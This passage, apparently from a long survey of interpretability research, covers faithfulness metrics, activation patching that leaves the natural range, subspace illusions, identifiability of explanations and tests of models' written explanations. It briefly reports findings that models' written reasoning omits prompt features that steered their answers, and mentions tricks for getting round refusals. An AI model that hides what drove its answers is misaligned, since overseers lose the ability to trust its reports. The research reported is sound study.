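| Mistral | 57.5 / 56.1 | 83.8 / 89.8 | 71.1 / 67.5 | 51.7 / 42.7 |
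| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 53.9 | 84.6 / 80.5 | 63.7 / 65.5 | 49.4 / 46.7 |
| LFM2 | 45.4 / 45.5 | 50.3 / 49.4 | 66.6 / 65.5 | 57.0 / 51.1 |

The largest gap is 44 percentage points, for Llama 3.2 on inference. The same highlighted tokens easily beat random ones under deletion but lose to them under infill. Gradient-based attributions scored about 84% under both interventions here, so the choice of intervention also changes which attribution method looks better. But the median gap across the 28 pairs is only about 3 points, and just three gaps exceed 12. In five pairs, changing the intervention moves the win rate across 55%, the threshold that Basu and Chakraborty set for positive evidence.

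They also found win rates below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and attribution method under deletion, and called these explanations "anti-faithful". Fourteen of the 18 used gradients, which in some examples ranked the word "a" above every adjective. The label is too strong for many of these cases, since half of the 18 win rates lie between 45% and 50%, close to chance. Still, a high raw score can hide a failure. In a related test on written reasoning steps, one model had a comprehensiveness score of 0.95 but a win rate against random steps of only 19%.

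Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness depends on the intervention method, and recommend reporting at least two. This is good advice, but agreement between deletion and infill is weaker evidence than they suggest. They describe infill as an in-distribution alternative to deletion, yet it can produce text like "gorgeous a seductive an", which is not normal English, so both methods may take the model outside its usual range. The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the intervention. For GPT-2 on short reviews, attention had a win rate of 72.7% with one wording and 43.4% with another. GPT-2 classified only 52% and 59% of reviews correctly with these prompts, so there may have been little reasoning to explain.

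### Patching one coordinate

People can see that a sentence is odd, but an activation vector is just a list of numbers. Grant and colleagues prove that patching can produce an abnormal vector even when every number in it is normal. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take the source vector c + (r, 0) and the target vector c + (0, r), which both lie on the edge. Copying the first coordinate from the source into the target gives c + (r, r), at a distance of

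√(r² + r²) = √2·r ≈ 1.41r

from the centre. Both coordinates have values that occur naturally, but never together. More generally, patching is certain to stay within the natural set only if that set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. The only convex shapes that meet this condition are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

The proof shows that some patches leave the disc, but not that most do. If the natural vectors cover the disc evenly and someone picks the source and target at random, only about 9.5% of patches land outside. The share may be much higher in real networks, whose activations have thousands of coordinates that depend on one another.

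Grant and colleagues compared natural activation vectors with vectors altered by three common techniques, using Llama models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. One technique adds the difference between two groups' average activations. Another converts activations into sparse autoencoder features and back. The third, distributed alignment search, learns which directions to swap. They measured the difference by earth mover's distance, the least average distance the points of one set must move to match the other. For all three techniques, the distance between altered and natural vectors was greater than the distance between two sets of natural vectors. This was true of the sparse autoencoder even though nobody had edited a feature. They stress that these results don't show that earlier conclusions were wrong, because leaving the natural range can be harmless.

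An intervention can produce an unusual activation vector without affecting later computation. If the next layer uses only h1 + h2, adding 1 to h1 and subtracting 1 from h2 has no effect on that layer. Similarly, if an activation matters only through its sign and is normally 5 for one kind of input, replacing that value with 1 may create a new combination of activations but cannot change the output. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. Someone studying how the layer adds h1 and h2 might care about the individual values even when the sum stays the same.

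### A hidden pathway

The harmful cases are those in which an altered vector activates a part of the network that natural vectors leave inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with four activations and three units in the next layer:

- u1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)
- u2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)
- u3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network assigns an input to class A if the score u1 + u2 + u3 is positive. A researcher subtracts the average B vector from the average A vector and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B vector.

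| Vector | (h1, h2, h3, h4) | u1 | u2 | u3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered B, case 1 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Altered B, case 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

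The network now assigns both altered vectors to class A, which seems to confirm that the added vector captures the difference between the classes. In case 2, the change works through u1, a unit that class A normally uses, but in case 1 it works entirely through u3, which is inactive for every natural vector.

Grant and colleagues suggest moving an altered vector to the nearest point between natural examples of class A. This removes the false confirmation in case 1, but it also removes the effect in case 2, because both altered vectors move to the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0. That point is the average of the two natural A vectors, but the network doesn't assign it to class A, so an average of natural states isn't necessarily a natural state.

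A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Suppose the network has a third class, C, and another part of the input contributes a number v. The class with the highest score wins, and A wins a tie with B:

- A = u1 + u2 + 0.5·u3
- B = 0.25
- C = u3 + v − 1

For the natural vectors in the table, C wins only if v exceeds a threshold that is always at least 1.25. For altered B in case 1, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores v − 0.5, so C wins when v exceeds 0.75. A researcher who tested the change only with v = 0 would see B turn into A and miss this side effect.

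To keep swapped vectors closer to natural ones, Grant and colleagues add a penalty when training distributed alignment search:

penalty = ½‖h_new − h*‖² − ½ cos(h_new, h*),

where h_new is the swapped vector and h* is the average of natural vectors with the values that the swap is meant to produce. On a language model, a small weight on this penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. On an artificial task with ten classes, training on the penalty alone instead of the model's behaviour reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy was almost unchanged (0.997 and 0.999).

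The penalty also helped when Grant and colleagues tested the learned directions on classes left out of the search. Over 30 training runs, the distance from natural vectors accounted for 73% of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. These runs used three training objectives, so other differences between the objectives may explain part of the relationship. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty reduces harmful and harmless divergence alike and does not guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. Its target is also an average, and the network may not treat that average as a normal member of the class, as in the small example.

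### The subspace-patching illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how a search for the best direction to patch can find a hidden pathway instead of the variable it is looking for. Their small network computes

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x, y = 2·h2 + h3.

The output always equals the input, and h3 carries the signal. The activation h1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is *disconnected*. The activation h2 could affect the output but is always 0, so it is *dormant*.

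With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, patching along the direction that combines h1 and h2 equally changes the base vector from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5. Copying h3 from the source would give the same output, but this patch leaves h3 unchanged. The two inputs have different values along the patched direction because h1 differs, and the patch uses that difference to turn on h2.

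Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, in the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes which name came first. One search covered an *MLP layer*, which processes each word's vector separately. Earlier work had found this layer unimportant for the task. It has 3,072 activations but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. Another search covered the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

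To detect the illusion, they removed the disconnected part of each direction and patched with the rest. The table shows how much the model's preference for the right name fell and the share of answers that changed to the wrong name. A reduction of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
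| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Best direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, while patching one direction within the layer removed nearly half of that preference. Most of the direction's effect vanished without its disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, kept most of its effect, so Makelov and colleagues accept it as a faithful representation of the names' order.

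Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend distributed alignment search, which several of them developed. They first argue that the test would also reject the correct direction, h3, in the small network. The connected part of h3 is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the increase from 1 to 5 produced by patching with all of h3.

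This result depends on whether one rescales the connected part. Makelov and colleagues define patching for directions of length 1, and if one rescales the connected part to that length, the output becomes 5. The same happens with the illusory direction, because its connected part points the same way. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps two fifths of its effect, which is more than h3 keeps. The test can't separate good directions from bad ones in this network, which has only one output. GPT-2's MLP layer has 768 outputs, which provide more information for the test.

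Wu and colleagues also regard changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 completes about 92% of the sentences correctly. They note that a large percentage reduction in preference can reflect a small change. For example, the reduction is about 50% if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2 normally favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and reducing that preference by 46.7% leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1, so the patch had a substantial effect even though it rarely changed the answer.

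Their criticism of a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The two groups agree about where GPT-2 represents the names' order. In their own experiment, Wu and colleagues obtained an accuracy of 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer. They disagree about whether high accuracy would be enough to show how the normal model works. In the small network, the illusory direction gives the predicted output on every swap, so its accuracy is 100%. Wu and colleagues accept it as a second, equally real way the network copies its input, since x = x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues admit that rotating the network's coordinates would make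 the illusory direction the faithful one, but they think this is unlikely in GPT-2 because it would require mixing activations from separate components.

Wu and colleagues also state that interchange interventions stay within the range of natural activations by construction. This is true if researchers copy an entire vector, but not if they copy only one direction. In the small network, natural vectors have the form (x, 0, x), but copying one direction produces (3, 2, 1). Makelov and colleagues' objection therefore still applies to claims about which activation normally carries the signal.

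### Training the model on the altered states

One remedy is to make the altered states part of the model's training. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, who work at the company Guide Labs, include this in their definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful for a given set of interventions if it meets two conditions:

- *Agreement*: the effect that the attribution predicts differs from the observed effect by no more than a stated tolerance.
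- *Validity*: the model's training has prepared it for the states that the interventions produce.

The general faithfulness score measures agreement, but whoever chooses the interventions is responsible for their validity. Madsen and colleagues' own model, Steerling-8B, is trained to fill in random words that have been replaced with a mask token, so masking a word to measure its importance gives the model a kind of input it saw in training. The model also computes the score of each possible next word as a sum of contributions from named concepts plus a remainder, so the effect of removing one contribution from that sum is known exactly.

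Unlike ROAR, this approach explains the same model that people use. Applying it to an existing model requires fine-tuning, which changes the model being explained. Basu and Chakraborty make this objection to F-Fidelity, a method that fine-tunes the model on altered inputs, because they think an auditor needs to know about the model as deployed. According to Madsen and colleagues, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

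Results on familiar inputs still need interpreting. A model trained to fill in masks may guess the hidden word from its context, so masking "terrible" in an otherwise scathing review may have little effect, even if replacing it with "wonderful" would have a large one. Madsen and colleagues' condition for internal changes also seems too weak. It counts edits to concepts as valid if they stay within observed ranges or use sampled values. In the disc example, both coordinates of the patched vector are within their observed ranges, but the vector is outside the disc.

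### Changing internal states only through the input

In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) suppresses a group of neurons without overwriting any activations. He gradually adjusts the input until the neurons' activations fall, and then checks which other neurons have changed. This avoids impossible internal states, because the network reaches every state along the way by processing an actual input.

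Suppressing neurons through the input has a drawback, because the input can also affect other neurons without going through the suppressed ones. In the earlier network where h1 and h2 both copy the input but only h1 affects the output, suppressing h2 through the input also suppresses h1, so h2 can wrongly seem to affect the output. This violates Woodward's requirement that a manipulation affect the outcome only through the chosen variable.

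Bleher's results have the same problem. He tested the method on tiny networks that assign points to the four quarters of a plane. In a hand-built network, the strongest links ran in both directions between early neurons and the later neuron for the correct quarter. Information flows only forward in this network, so the later neuron can't influence the earlier ones. The links are good evidence that these neurons work on the same feature, which is what Bleher wants to find, but they aren't causal effects of one neuron on another. Untrained networks also produced link structures about as large as those of trained networks, so a large structure isn't evidence of learning.

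*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes a way to intervene directly on a layer while keeping its activations close to normal. Researchers fit a curved surface to natural activations, then replace the layer's activation with another point on that surface. If natural activations formed a ring, for example, the researchers would move around the ring instead of cutting across its empty middle. This works only if the surface fits well. The method also can't separate two activations that always vary together, because staying on the surface means changing both.

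### When an off-distribution result is informative

Testing whether one activation matters independently of another may require a combination of values that never occurs naturally. The result can support some claims about the model but not others. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, setting h2 to 1 raises the output by 2. This is good evidence that the output depends on h2 in the code, but no evidence that h2 helps produce the network's normal outputs, since h2 is always 0 in normal runs.

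To support a claim about how the normal model works, researchers need to show that the effect comes from the same parts of the network that produce it in ordinary runs. They can check whether an intervention activates units that are usually inactive, as u3 was, and whether the effect remains when they remove the disconnected part of a patch. They can also repeat the test in different contexts and compare it with random changes of the same size. The effect is less likely to be an artefact if it persists when they replace an activation with several natural values instead of zero.

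An intervention can also miss a real cause, even when no other part of the network compensates for the change. For example, if y = |h − 1| and h is normally 2, setting h to 0 leaves y at 1, although smaller changes to h would alter it.

Some investigations study unusual behaviour, such as how a model responds to garbled text or a deliberate attack. An off-distribution input is then a fair test because a user could type it. How the model behaves in an internal state that no input can produce does not show what a user could make it do, although it may matter to anyone who can edit the model's activations directly.

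## Whether intervention results single out one explanation

Even if an intervention keeps a network within its normal range, several incompatible explanations may predict the result correctly. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the available data could in principle determine its value. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if the evidence rules out every rival that differs from it in ways that matter. In the small network where h1 and h2 both copied the input, recordings could not show which of the two drove the output, but two interventions could. In other networks, interventions may not be enough to decide between explanations.

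### Two sufficient causes

Let y = a OR b, and suppose both inputs are 1. Setting either input alone to 0 leaves y at 1, while setting both to 0 changes y to 0. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. The table compares the true results with the predictions of three false explanations.

| Intervention | True y | "y = a" | "y = b" | "y is always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do(a = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
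| do(b = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(a = 0, b = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each false explanation passes two of the three tests. A researcher who removes inputs one at a time will conclude that neither matters. A researcher who looks for a small circuit will find that one input, a or b, is enough without the other, and may report whichever they find first.

All three interventions together rule out the false explanations in the table. They do not settle which input caused the output on this occasion, because that depends on what "cause" means. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of *actual cause* for such cases in the early 2000s, and Halpern revised it in 2015. In the revised version, one or more variables having the values they did is an actual cause of an outcome if:

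1. The variables really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
2. Changing those variables would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller group of those variables meets the second condition.

Changing a alone does not prevent y = 1, whether or not one holds b at 1. Changing both inputs does, so the pair is the cause and each input is part of it. Under the earlier version, one could sometimes hold other variables at values they did not have. With b set to 0, y depends on a, so each input counted as a cause by itself. The two versions differ on whether there are two causes or one joint cause, but the inputs are relevant under both. The third condition also solves the problem with Baron's loan example, where an ignored postcode could count as part of a cause. Changing income alone would flip the decision, so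 the pair of income and postcode is not minimal.

The definition treats a backup differently. Let the main component be m = x, the backup b = x AND NOT m, and the output y = m OR b. With x = 1, m is 1, b is 0 and y is 1. Setting m to 0 turns the backup on, so y stays at 1. But the second condition allows one to hold b at its actual value of 0 while changing m, and then y falls to 0. The main component is therefore a cause by itself. Researchers can run this test on a network by recording the later activations and holding them fixed during the ablation, although the combination (x = 1 with m and b both 0) never occurs in normal operation.

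### Backup components in language models

Language models do compensate for missing parts. When Kevin Wang and colleagues removed the attention heads that copy the right name to the output in the Mary and John task, GPT-2 Small's preference for that name fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that ablating one attention layer of a language model often led a later layer to compensate for part of the effect. They called this the *hydra effect*. It occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

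Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found similar compensation in several families of models in 2024. It was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts, sometimes overshooting the original effect. Some of it came from rescaling rather than from backup components. Language models rescale their final activation vector to a standard size, so removing one contribution can enlarge the others. This could restore up to 30% of a head's direct effect.

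*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper about false findings in the field, classifies the hydra effect as overdetermination. That term fits components that are all active at once and each sufficient alone. A component that becomes active only after another fails is more like b in the second example, where the main component gets sole credit under Halpern's definition. An ablation that changes nothing can't distinguish these cases from each other, or from a component that does nothing.

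### Removing transistors one at a time

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested single-part interventions on a system that engineers understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers, and ran three video games on it. They then removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games.

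The transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a game fails if it needs an operation that depends on a removed transistor. Jonas and Kording therefore call it grossly misleading to conclude that a transistor needed only for *Donkey Kong* is a *Donkey Kong* transistor. The measured effects are correct, but they don't show what the transistor does or whether another game would need it.

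The 1,565 transistors with no effect are just as hard to interpret, because some may have backups and others may belong to operations that these games never use. Removing them in pairs would reveal some of the backups, but there are more than 1.2 million pairs, and a function with two backups would still work.

### Counting the explanations of a small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations that pass common tests in networks small enough to search extensively. The first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

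They first enumerated the possible circuits and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then tried to label every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate. A neuron can often take more than one label. For example, if it adds its two inputs, its activation is 0, 1, 1 or 2 for the four possible pairs. Counting anything above 0.5 as "on" makes it an OR gate, while a threshold of 1.5 makes it an AND gate. The labels in a circuit have to fit together, but the average circuit still had about 536 complete sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

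They also searched in the other direction, starting from two algorithms that compute XOR from simpler gates. XOR can be computed as "a or b, but not both", for instance, or as "a without b, or b without a". For each algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that behaved like its intermediate variables when activations were swapped between runs. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

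The 159 matches are stronger evidence against identifiability than the 45,543 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues checked the gate labels only against ordinary activations, so swaps might have eliminated many of them. The 85 circuits had to work alone, but they did not have to pass the completeness test, which checks whether a circuit breaks in the same way as the full network. The count of 159 may also be too high, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two incompatible explanations. If one layer computes a value and the next passes it on, both locations may be correct. The finding that two different algorithms matched the same network perfectly is harder to dismiss.

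Other work also distinguishes whether an algorithm matches a network from where the algorithm is in that network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself locate each of the algorithm's variables in the network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the map between a given network and algorithm is not unique.

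As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so networks that learn only one may exaggerate the problem. But the problem persisted in a larger network with the more realistic task of distinguishing handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to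 reject an entirely different explanation.

### Maps flexible enough to fit anything

Distributed alignment search rotates a network's activations to find directions that match an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search can use any reversible map instead of a rotation. They proved that some map then gives a perfect match between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five assumptions:

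- One could list the possible inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The adding example shows roughly why. Suppose a network correctly adds three numbers, a, b and c, but never computes S = a + b. With the base input (1, 2, 3), swapping in S = 9 from another run should change the output to 12. Different inputs have different activations, so a flexible enough map can work out S from the activations even though the network doesn't use it. No ordinary run combines S = 9 with everything else from (1, 2, 3), so the map can translate this combination into any unused activation vector, including one that makes the network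 output 12. The swap succeeds because the map contains the algorithm, so it isn't evidence that the network uses that algorithm.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, because the proof does not show that anyone could find one in practice. In their first task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that both pairs contain identical objects or neither does. With rotations, the share of successful swaps fell sharply in the third layer of a trained network, which suggests that the variables are hard to reach there. With flexible maps, nearly all swaps succeeded in every layer. The most flexible map also succeeded in over 80% of swaps on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

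They then used the Mary and John task with Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm determines the order of the names and then uses it to choose the answer. Flexible maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but its score under the most flexible map was nearly perfect from the start.

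The theorem does not cover random networks, because they do not perform the task, so these experiments show that the problem extends beyond what was proved. They also show that the problem has practical limits. In the first task, a third algorithm stayed near 50% even with the flexible maps, probably because the maps were not flexible enough. In the Mary and John task, the maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed when the names were also new.

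### Restricting the maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that philosophers have seen this problem before. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if physical states can be mapped to computational states freely enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that a flexible map can fit to it. Such a map gives someone real control over the network, so an interventionist who cares only about control has no reason to object.

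Geiger, Harding and Icard deny that every such match is a good explanation, because people usually want to know what a system will do in cases they have not tried. Suppose a child sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and can tell whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain identical items or both contain different ones. If she does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, she should also manage with arrows in place of faces. A map that stores the right answers for familiar inputs supports no such prediction. The researchers therefore want to allow only maps that follow the way the system works. Allowing only linear maps is one option, but the researchers expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

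This is a reasonable answer, and trying new names is a good example of the test it requires. It also means that successful swaps are not enough, since someone has to justify the restriction on other grounds. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how flexible a map should be.

Linear maps can also create false matches, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. Suppose a language model records whether the subject of a sentence is a man (g = −1) or a woman (g = 1), and separately whether the verb should be singular (n = −1) or plural (n = 1). It chooses "are" if n is positive and "is" otherwise, regardless of g. Now define new coordinates u = g and v = n − g, so n = u + v.

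- "The man next to the counter" has g = −1 and n = −1, so u = −1 and v = 0.
- "The woman next to the counter" has g = 1 and n = −1, so u = 1 and v = −2.

Copying u = 1 from the second run into the first gives n = 1 + 0 = 1, and the model outputs "are". Copying u = −1 from the first run into the second gives n = −3, and the model outputs "is". The swaps support the absurd rule that women take plural verbs, because the map connects two directions that the model keeps separate. This resembles the subspace-patching illusion, except that n is not dormant, since the model uses it whenever a subject is plural.

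The researchers found this gender rule in a real model, the billion-parameter Pythia, using a rotation followed by a linear map of only two coordinates. The same kind of map also made the "carried one" in Llama-3.1's additions look much more convincing than rotations alone had. They then moved the activations around the two-dimensional plane the map had found and recorded the answers. One diagonal of the plane separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and along the other the answer rose or fell by ten. All the natural activations lay in a region where the answer did not change.

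For subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the activations for singular sentences already lay where the model chooses singular verbs, and those for plural sentences where it chooses plural verbs. This suggests checking whether activations along the direction that changes the output already vary with the variable in normal runs, as they should if the network really uses it.

As further evidence, Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed the two dimensions found for the carry. Accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. They acknowledge that a small drop does not prove that the model ignores these dimensions, because other components may have compensated.

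### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found statistically significant responses in the salmon's brain because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses "dead salmon" for any analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to have no relevant mechanism. Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores on random language models are a clear example.

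The paper's first remedy is to run the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights and see how often they score as well as the trained one. With B copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. If the trained network and all 20 copies score 100% under a flexible map, the p-value is 21/21 = 1, and the score is no evidence of anything the network has learned. If the trained network scores 95% and no copy exceeds 60%, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

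Researchers can also randomise only one block of layers, or use a partly trained version of the network, to test more specific alternatives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls beating a random network a low bar. The test can reject explanations that would fit almost any network, but it can't choose between two algorithms that both fit the trained network. It may also fail to reject the false gender rule, because that rule relies on a direction that controls verbs in the trained model and that a random copy would probably lack.

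A second remedy is to state which question an explanation is supposed to answer. Researchers have to report a distribution μ over causal queries and a measure of error, as with the general faithfulness score, and also the set E of admissible explanations. The task is identifiable if only one explanation in E has the lowest average error, ignoring differences that the researchers declared irrelevant in advance.

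In the OR example, suppose E contains the true equation and the three false ones. If μ includes only the removal of single inputs, "y = a OR b" and "y is always 1" both have zero error. Adding the removal of both inputs at once to μ leaves only the true equation. Dropping "y is always 1" from E would also leave a single explanation, but by assumption rather than by evidence. The paper recommends richer interventions mainly for overdetermined systems, and a narrower E mainly for methods such as probes, where many models fit the same observations. If several explanations remain, it recommends reporting all of them. That is easy with two equations but not with 3,209 circuits, where describing what the circuits have in common would be more useful than listing them.

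### Counterfactuals that anyone can run

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers often make claims at a higher level of Pearl's hierarchy than their evidence supports. Their main example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer's activations, the layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing the activations produces more refusals, the researchers have shown a causal effect on the tested prompts, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the change will work against new tricks for getting round refusals. Similarly, when removing a circuit changes a behaviour, researchers often call that circuit the key mediator of the behaviour, although removing a different circuit might have had the same effect.

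Joshi and colleagues also claim that counterfactuals about a model "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They mean questions about what the model would have output for the same prompt under an intervention that nobody observed. This is a serious obstacle in medicine. Suppose 40 of 100 patients recover without a drug and 60 of a similar 100 recover with it. These rates are consistent with a drug that helped 20 people and harmed nobody, but also with one that cured all 60 who would otherwise have stayed ill and harmed all 40 who would otherwise have recovered.

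Researchers can avoid this problem with a deterministic network, because they can rerun it. If an intervention raises the number of refusals from 40 to 60 in 100 prompts, they can run each prompt with and without it and count how many answers changed in each direction. If the model picks its words at random, they can save the random numbers and reuse them. The claim is therefore wrong for a specified change to the activations of a model that researchers can run. In Joshi and colleagues' own example, researchers can conclude that an intervention would have caused a refusal in one particular run.

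Their claim is more convincing for counterfactuals about concepts. "The model would have refused if it had recognised the danger" does not specify a change to the activations. Someone has to decide which change amounts to recognising the danger, and two reasonable choices may lead to different answers, as with the two ways of raising total cholesterol. Running both shows what each change does, but not which one counts as recognising the danger. Outsiders also can't alter the activations of a model that a company keeps private. And nobody can try every intervention, so a general claim always goes beyond the runs that support it.

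According to Joshi and colleagues, the claim that a sparse autoencoder's features correspond to one unique set of concepts is also a counterfactual one. But uniqueness seems to be a different problem, because researchers could verify any number of counterfactuals about individual prompts and still have several explanations that predict them all, as Méloux and colleagues did with XOR.

Joshi and colleagues turn to *causal representation learning* to determine when an explanation is unique. This field studies which hidden variables one can recover from data and under what assumptions. One of its methods trains on pairs of texts that differ in some unknown concepts. If the concepts vary in enough different ways across the pairs, the method provably recovers each one, but not its scale or the order of the concepts. But if sentiment and topic always change together, the method can't separate them,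 however large the model or the dataset.

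## Testing the explanations that models write

A chatbot that has ranked two job applicants can also write a reason for its choice. Anyone can read this explanation, and getting it doesn't require access to the model's activations. But the model produces the reason the same way it produces any other text, so the reason may have little to do with how the model chose. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a biasing feature in a prompt could change a model's answers while the model's written reasoning systematically failed to mention that feature. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer changed.

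The two experiments test different properties. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation *explanatorily* faithful if it reflects how the model decided, a broader use of the term than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's. Reasoning is *causally* faithful if the answer depends on it. An explanation written after the answer can't be causally faithful, because the answer already exists. Reasoning written before the answer can be causally faithful and still mislead. For example, the reasoning may determine the answer but never mention that a hint in the prompt steered it toward option B.

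### Editing the input and looking for a mention

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues proposed the *counterfactual test* in 2023. Researchers insert a word into the input and run the model again. If the answer changes, they check whether the new explanation contains the word. Let I_i be 1 if edit i changes the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let E_i be 1 if the explanation mentions the edit. The score is the share of influential edits that get a mention:

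CT = Σ E_i·I_i / Σ I_i.

A model can get a perfect score by repeating its whole input in every explanation, which tells the reader nothing about what mattered. In 2024, Noah Siegel and colleagues proposed a *correlational* version that also counts edits with little effect:

CCT = corr(E_i, T_i),

where T_i is half the sum of the absolute changes in the answer probabilities. A simpler version, the *phi-CCT*, replaces T_i with I_i, so researchers need only the model's text and not its probabilities.

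*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model must choose whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose three models react identically to four inserted words but explain their answers differently.

| Inserted word | Change in probability | Answer changes | Model A mentions it | Model B mentions it | Model C mentions it |
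|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "secretly" | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "grudgingly" | 0.7 | yes | no | yes | no |
| "lengthy" (report) | 0.1 | no | no | yes | yes |
| "large" (office) | 0.1 | no | no | yes | no |
| **CT** | | | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **CCT** | | | 0.73 | 0 | 0.14 |
| **phi-CCT** | | | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |

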